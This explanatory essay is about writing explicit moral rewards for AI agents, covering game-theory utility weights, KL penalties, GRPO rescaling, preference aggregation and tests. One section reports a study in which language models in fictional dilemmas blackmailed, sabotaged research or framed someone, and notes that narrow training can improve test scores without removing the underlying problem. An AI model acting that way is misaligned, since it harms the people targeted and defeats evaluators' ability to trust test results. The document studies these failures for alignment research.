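*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of training, tested whether the effects transfer to much less similar settings. After training only on numerical games between several agents, with no moral language in the prompts, a language model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games.

The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity, the family that includes Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, produced no such transfer. The improvement also required an environment whose difficulty suited the model's ability.

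One possible reason is that pairwise games are too easy to solve with a fixed rule. Against a single opponent, an agent can do well by always cooperating or by copying the last move, and neither rule transfers well to other settings. In a public goods game, a contribution benefits several people at once, and the agent can't decide what to do by copying one player's last move. An agent that learns to contribute might therefore develop a more general tendency to avoid harming others. This is only a guess, and the length of the games or the size of the rewards might also explain the difference.

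The 35% reduction is the best case, equivalent to going from 20 harmful actions to 13. The average reduction across models and environments must be smaller unless every combination did equally well. A drop in harmful actions is also hard to interpret unless the agent still completes its tasks, because an agent that does less of everything will do less harm. If fine-tuning of any kind were enough, both types of game should have helped. The contrast between them therefore suggests that the content of the games mattered, which Lu and colleagues' safety tests could not show. It is still unclear whether the moral reward was needed, but training on the same public goods games with a selfish reward would show that.

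## What the cases imply for writing a moral reward

A designer who trains an agent on an explicit moral reward has to choose the reward's terms and weights, decide whose preferences the weights represent, and check what the agent learned. The experiments on people are relevant to all of these steps but settle few of them.

### Copying people, correcting them or predicting them

An estimated utility function reflects whatever motives influenced the participants' choices. The average envy weight of 0.467 probably reflects some anger at stingy proposers, and about a tenth of the Zurich students belonged to a type that would pay to make a richer person poorer.

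One argument for copying these terms is that they protect the people who have them. A responder with the average envy weight rejects any offer below 24% of the pie, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers 24%. A responder without envy accepts even a tiny share, so the same proposer offers almost nothing. An agent that bargains for a client could therefore do worse without an envy term. But the threat of rejection works only if the proposer knows about it beforehand, and an envy weight also affects choices where there is nobody to deter. In one of the Berlin treatments, the decider could give two other people either 16 and 5 marks or 10 and 1, at no cost. An agent with the average human weights would choose 10 and 1, which leaves both people with less. A designer who wants deterrence could instead reward the agent for refusing offers below a fixed share.

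People's choices are poor evidence of their moral standards, which weakens a second argument for copying what people do, that designers have no special authority over moral questions. Krupka and Weber's raters overwhelmingly judged an equal split the most appropriate action, yet most dictators kept more than half, so a designer who copied the dictators would be overruling the raters. The designer would also have to choose whom to copy, since about half of Swiss adults were inequality averse but hardly any Zurich students were.

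Correcting people's preferences by removing a term can leave the formula unable to rank the options. Suppose the designer keeps the guilt weight and sets the envy weight to zero. In the Berlin game where the decider always received 4 marks and both of the others received more, every option then gets the same score. A term for the total or the lowest payoff could break such ties, but only the total would work in this game, because the lowest payoff is always 4. Economics students and other people disagreed about whether the total should count.

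The designer can also leave the estimates out of the reward and use them only to predict how people will respond to the agent. Suppose an agent proposes splits to responders who have the envy weights Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999. A selfish agent would offer a third of the pie, and one responder in ten would reject it, leaving both with nothing. An agent rewarded for the total payoff would use the same prediction but offer at least 44%, which everyone would accept. Lu and colleagues did this when they took the moral agent's beliefs about other players from the Tilburg data but chose its Kantian weight themselves.

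The evidence best supports using the formulas for prediction, because that is what researchers fitted them to do. But they predict groups better than individuals, and the estimates come from people who were dealing with other people, not machines. Accurate predictions are also dangerous if the agent is selfish, because it can use them to find the lowest offer people will accept. The reward itself therefore has to give some weight to other people's payoffs, and the designer has to defend that weight by moral argument.

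### From choice noise to a training penalty

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model gives a trained agent its own version of choice noise. If π is the trained policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action, and π_ref is the original one, the trainer's objective is

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and positive otherwise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes τ as setting how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the original model.

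Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where r(a) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = τ × log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + τ × log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

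τ × log Z − τ × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the trained policy. The second term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. If the original model gives every action the same probability, π_ref cancels out and π* is the logit rule with τ in place of the choice noise λ.

Economists have derived similar rules by assuming that deciding takes effort. *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002) derives the logit rule from the assumption that it takes effort to carry out a choice without mistakes. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay) models people for whom learning about their options takes effort. The resulting formula weights each option by how promising it looked beforehand, and this weight plays the role of π_ref.

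Unlike λ, τ is a value the trainer chooses, and lowering it makes the agent follow the formula more literally, including the formula's mistakes. The table applies the pooled guilt weight from Tilburg, β = 0.24, to a second mover who can return cooperation. It leaves out envy and the Kantian term and assumes an original model that cooperates half the time. The first value of τ is the choice noise estimated for the Tilburg subjects, applied here to a single decision.

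| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Utility gained by cooperating | Cooperates at τ = 7.19 | At τ = 1 | At τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 9.4 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 4.2 | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | −0.6 | 48% | 35% | 0% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | −5.8 | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the guilt weight by its published standard error, from 0.24 to 0.26, changes the gain in the third game from −0.6 to 0.6. The cooperation rate barely changes at τ = 7.19, but at τ = 0.1 it rises from almost 0% to almost 100%.

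Trainers often use penalties much weaker than these. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as a common value. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the original model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely under the best policy. Real training usually stops well short of that policy but moves toward it.

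The original model matters too. GX-Chen and colleagues write the result as

log odds after training = log odds before training + (difference in reward)/τ

Suppose a model starts out cooperating 98% of the time, as GPT-4o did when returning cooperation, and trains on a selfish reward that pays 1 point more for defecting. At τ = 1, the best policy still cooperates 95% of the time. It cooperates less than half the time only if τ is below about 0.26. A designer who tested the agent at τ = 1 might credit the selfish reward for cooperation that came from the original model.

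When a moral reward is the same for two actions, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the original model, whatever the value of τ. Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward has such a tie when the other player has defected.

### Points, dollars and cents

Multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change which option the Fehr–Schmidt formula ranks highest, but it makes every difference in reward 100 times as large. This has the same effect on the best policy as dividing τ by 100. In the second game in the table, cooperating gains 4.2 points. If a point is worth 50 cents, as in Lu and colleagues' prompts, that is $2.10, or 210 cents. With τ = 10 and an original model that cooperates half the time, the trained agent cooperates 60% of the time if the reward is in points, 55% if in dollars and practically always if in cents.

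People don't become a hundred times more consistent when the stakes are a hundred times higher. Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 that still found many of the familiar social behaviors. Lu and colleagues found that raising the value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference to GPT-4o's choices. A designer could therefore divide all payoffs by the amount at stake before computing the reward, but then cheating someone out of a dollar would count as much as cheating them out of a million.

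Some training algorithms rescale rewards whether or not the designer intends it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many trainers use for language models, generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that any multiplier shared by all the responses to a prompt cancels out. It therefore doesn't matter whether payoffs are in dollars or cents, but information about how much is at stake is also lost. With two responses per prompt, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference in reward matters. A pair of responses in the third game of the table would then push the agent toward defection as hard as a pair in the fourth, although the formula gives defection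 only a slightly higher reward in the third.

The division can also cancel the weight a designer gives to a moral term added to the task reward. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, all of them fail, and one earns a moral bonus of 0.01. After GRPO's rescaling, that attempt scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. A bonus of 1 would have produced the same scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a general version of this result for groups in which every attempt fails. A moral term with a small weight, meant only to break ties, may therefore dominate training on the hardest tasks.

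Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the original scale, so the designer has to choose the units deliberately. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division also improved results when rewards were noisy. A published weight is of little use to others without the payoff units, penalty strength and rescaling method.

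### Three types and one agent

Choosing weights also means deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Bruhin and colleagues found three types among students in Zurich. When they were ahead, strong altruists (40% of the students) put a weight of 0.46 on the other person's payoff, moderate altruists (47%) put 0.13, and envious students (12%) put −0.15. The average weight is 0.23, which matches none of the three types.

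Suppose an agent has 800 points, another person has 200, and the agent can give up 20 points to raise the other's payoff by 100. With a weight of w on the other's payoff, giving changes utility by

−(1 − w) × 20 + w × 100 = 120w − 20

Giving is worthwhile if w is above 0.167. An agent with the average weight of 0.23 therefore gives, although about 60% of the students had weights that imply refusing. The same thing happens whenever it costs between about 15 and 30 cents to give someone a dollar:

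| Cost of giving a dollar | Students whose type would give | Agent with average weight | Agent with median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 88% | Gives | Gives |
| 20 cents | 40% | Gives | Refuses |
| 50 cents | 40% | Refuses | Refuses |

This doesn't prove that averaging is wrong. The formula is linear in w, so an agent with the average weight maximizes the average of everyone's utilities. Unlike a majority vote, that average accounts for how much people care, and a strong altruist gains more utility from the gift (35 points) than a moderate altruist loses (4).

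But that comparison depends on a choice of scale that no experiment can settle. Dividing a person's utility function by 1 − w gives own payoff + [w/(1 − w)] × other's payoff, which ranks every outcome in the same order, so the person's choices don't favor either form. Yet averaging the three types in this form produces an agent that would pay about 40 cents to give someone a dollar, instead of 30.

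Majority choice avoids the problem of scale. When people differ in only one weight and choose between two options, a threshold weight separates those who prefer one option from those who prefer the other. The person with the median weight is always in the majority, so an agent with that weight makes the majority's choice at every price. In Zurich, the median weight is 0.13, which is the weight of the moderate altruists.

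When a model has two weights, an agent given the median of each can choose against the majority. Suppose a population is one third selfish people, one third people with an envy weight of 1 and no guilt, and one third people with a guilt weight of 0.8 and no envy. The median of each weight is zero. Each person can choose either 10 for themselves with 14 and 6 for two others, or 9 for everyone. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the first option is worth 10 to the selfish third, 8 to the envious third and 8.4 to the guilty third, while the equal split is worth 9 to all of them. Two thirds of the population therefore prefer the equal split, but an agent with the median weights chooses the first option. To follow the majority, the designer would have to take a vote on each decision, and with three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

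A third possibility is to use a mixture of agents, with each type represented in proportion to its share of the population. In the example above, 40% of the agents would give and 60% would refuse, as the students' weights imply. Saponara and colleagues did something similar by prompting models with a range of human weights, which brought the models' play closer to people's. Training on a single reward will not produce this variety by itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a policy toward a few outcomes, and that the drift penalty only counteracts this.

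A mixture is useful for simulating a population but hard to justify as a moral policy. Two people in the same position would get different treatment depending on which agent they met, and one agent in eight would be envious. The designer could leave out the envious agents, but that would again mean correcting people's preferences.

Fitting an agent to each user respects differences between users without lotteries. Five choices can be enough to identify a strong altruist with near certainty, but about a quarter of the Zurich students changed type within three months, so the agent would need to keep checking the user's type. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) built a method for interactively tuning a single reinforcement-learning agent to a variety of preferences, which avoids training a separate agent for each. They tested it on a delivery task and an emergency task in which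 norms conflicted.

The ethical objection to personal fitting is that a moral reward mostly concerns people other than the user. A selfish landlord would get a selfish agent, and the tenants would have no say. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* proposes combining written rewards with learned ones. This suggests a compromise in which a fixed rule protects third parties whoever the user is, and personal weights apply only within its limits. Developers who use ordinary training on human feedback rarely address this problem openly. A single reward model fitted to many raters' rankings is also a representative agent, and its weights are harder to find.

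### A testing procedure

The failures in the earlier experiments suggest that, before anyone relies on a trained agent, the designer should calculate which action the reward favors in each test case. If that action is unacceptable, the reward is at fault. If the action is acceptable but the agent does something else, the training is at fault. In Defective Coordination, where players do best by defecting, the reward was at fault for Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent, and the training was at fault for their utilitarian agent.

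| Test | Sign of failure | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A game outside the training set | The agent contradicts its formula | Lu and colleagues' selfish agent turned down 25 points to get 10 |
| A game where the usual action is wrong | The agent repeats the trained action | Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent cooperated and lowered the total |
| An added option | The odds between the old options shift | Half of List's givers stopped giving when they could take $1 |
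| Unequal roles | The poorer agent gives up or attacks | Demir and colleagues' low earners did both, under different rewards |
| Weights re-estimated for each game | The weights differ between games | The selfish agent's envy weight was near zero overall but above 0.3 in ultimatum games |

Games outside the training set should have payoffs on both sides of the point where the formula switches from one action to another. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 runs of one game and 2.5 with 400. Several games with 50 runs each are usually more useful than one game with 400, because they can show whether the agent responds to payoffs or follows a fixed habit.

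The correct prediction for the test with an added option depends on the reward. Adding an option to steal should leave the odds between giving and keeping unchanged if the reward depends only on final payoffs, but not if it uses ratings like Krupka and Weber's. The designer should decide before the test whether such a shift is acceptable.

To test unequal roles, the tester can put the same agent in both positions of a game like Demir and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where one prisoner always gets a longer sentence. The tester should also swap the action labels, reorder the payoff table and change the units, because the first two changes confused Tennant and colleagues' agents.

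Re-estimating the weights shows whether the agent learned the intended motive or another one that happens to produce the same choices. Lu and colleagues could not easily separate guilt from Kantian concern, because their moral agent expected others to act as it did. A tester can get around this by stating in the prompt how often other players cooperate. Take a second mover in the game with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10 who would also cooperate when moving first. With a guilt weight of 0.6 and no Kantian concern, this player returns cooperation however many first movers cooperate. With a Kantian weight of 0.5 and no guilt, the player returns it only if

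0.5 × (2 × 55 − 90 − 10) ≥ 0.5 × q × (90 − 55)

where q is the share of first movers who cooperate. The condition holds when q is below about 0.29. Telling the agent that q is 10% in one set of runs and 90% in another would therefore separate the two motives, provided that the agent believes the prompt.

None of these tests is useful if the agent has trained on the test games, because a good score may then reflect only familiarity with them.

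### Written principles as the alternative

Developers can also try to shape an agent's conduct by training it on explanations of how it should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

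Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas close to the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits of its behavior. They call such training risky because it lowers the rate of misconduct on the test without removing much of the underlying problem.

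Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked better even though it looked much less like the test. Three million tokens (small chunks of text) of this material improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate of misconduct was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

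In one experiment, training on a large collection of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The first of these results resembles what happened to the agents trained on prisoner's dilemmas, which learned the right choice in familiar cases and often the wrong one elsewhere. A related experiment suggests why written explanations might help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma could likewise teach an agent to raise the total payoff, to avoid betraying cooperators or just to pick the first option.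 Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same dilemmas, after giving one copy documents about total payoff and the other documents about betrayal. They could then test whether the documents had made a difference by using a game in which both players do best by defecting.

Kutasov and colleagues, though, tested conduct that almost everyone condemns. A moral reward also has to settle trade-offs between legitimate interests, such as whether to give up 20 cents so that someone else gains a dollar. A model could follow a principle of fairness and still have no definite answer. Kutasov and colleagues also used small and mid-sized models, and they don't claim to know exactly why the documents work.

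In 2025, language models with ordinary safety training did not reliably handle conflicts between morality and payoff. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine of them in a simulation called MoralSim. The models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, framed either neutrally or as business decisions about honoring a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and some versions eliminated any player whose payoff was too low.

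| Model | Moral choices, neutral version | Moral choices, business versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

A moral context made every model more cooperative, but none was consistent. All of them cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when they risked elimination. Rewording the prompt changed the share of moral choices by only about 2 percentage points in the cases Backmann and colleagues checked. GPT-4o's rate was 20% in the neutral version, far below the 98% rate at which it returned cooperation in the Tilburg games. Neither figure describes a general disposition, because the two setups differ in many ways, including the opponents and how much room the model had to reason.

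MoralSim counts cooperation with a constant defector as the moral choice, so its scores need careful interpretation. An agent that cooperated only with cooperators would score about 50%. This scoring rule seems too strict for the contract version, where the partner has already broken the agreement. It is more reasonable for the privacy and pollution versions, where a rival's misconduct doesn't excuse harming the public. Yet most models behaved best in the contract version and worst in the privacy version.

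The privacy version also exposes a weakness of simple moral rewards that count only the companies' payoffs and leave out the users. Two companies split the market evenly if both respect users' privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of the users. The companies' total is the same in both cases, so a reward equal to the sum of their payoffs doesn't penalize a single violator. Guilt about getting ahead of a rival prevents the violation only if its weight, β, is at least 0.5. With the average human weight of 0.331, the agent would violate privacy.

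### Replies for explicit rewards

Advocates of written rewards can answer that anyone can find this flaw before training and calculate a fix. If the whole market is worth 100, an agent with the average guilt weight gets 75 − 0.331 × 50 = 58.5 from violating privacy and 50 from respecting it. Any penalty above 8.5 for harm to users reverses the choice. Someone who objects to the behavior of a model trained on a constitution can't calculate a fix from the text.

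They can also point out that narrow training fails with or without a formula. Kutasov and colleagues' first training set contained no utility function, and it transferred poorly. Explicit rewards have done better with more varied material. *MoralReason* rewarded a model for following a given moral theory in written dilemmas and tested it on dilemmas unlike those in training. The model's agreement score for deontological ethics rose by 0.45 to 0.66. Training toward utilitarianism also worked, though training toward virtue ethics did not. In *Pedagogical Games*, training on public goods games reduced harmful actions in unrelated text environments.

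The last reply is that written principles don't remove the need for a reward. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning, and that developers still have to find ways to make rewards consistent with the constitution. If an agent reads about fairness and then trains on profit alone, the training may undo what it learned from reading. In a negotiation, for example, developers could combine documents that explain why the other side's interests matter with a reward that subtracts a stated amount for harming them. Kutasov and colleagues found that their methods added to one another, but nobody has yet shown that a social utility function would add anything to them.
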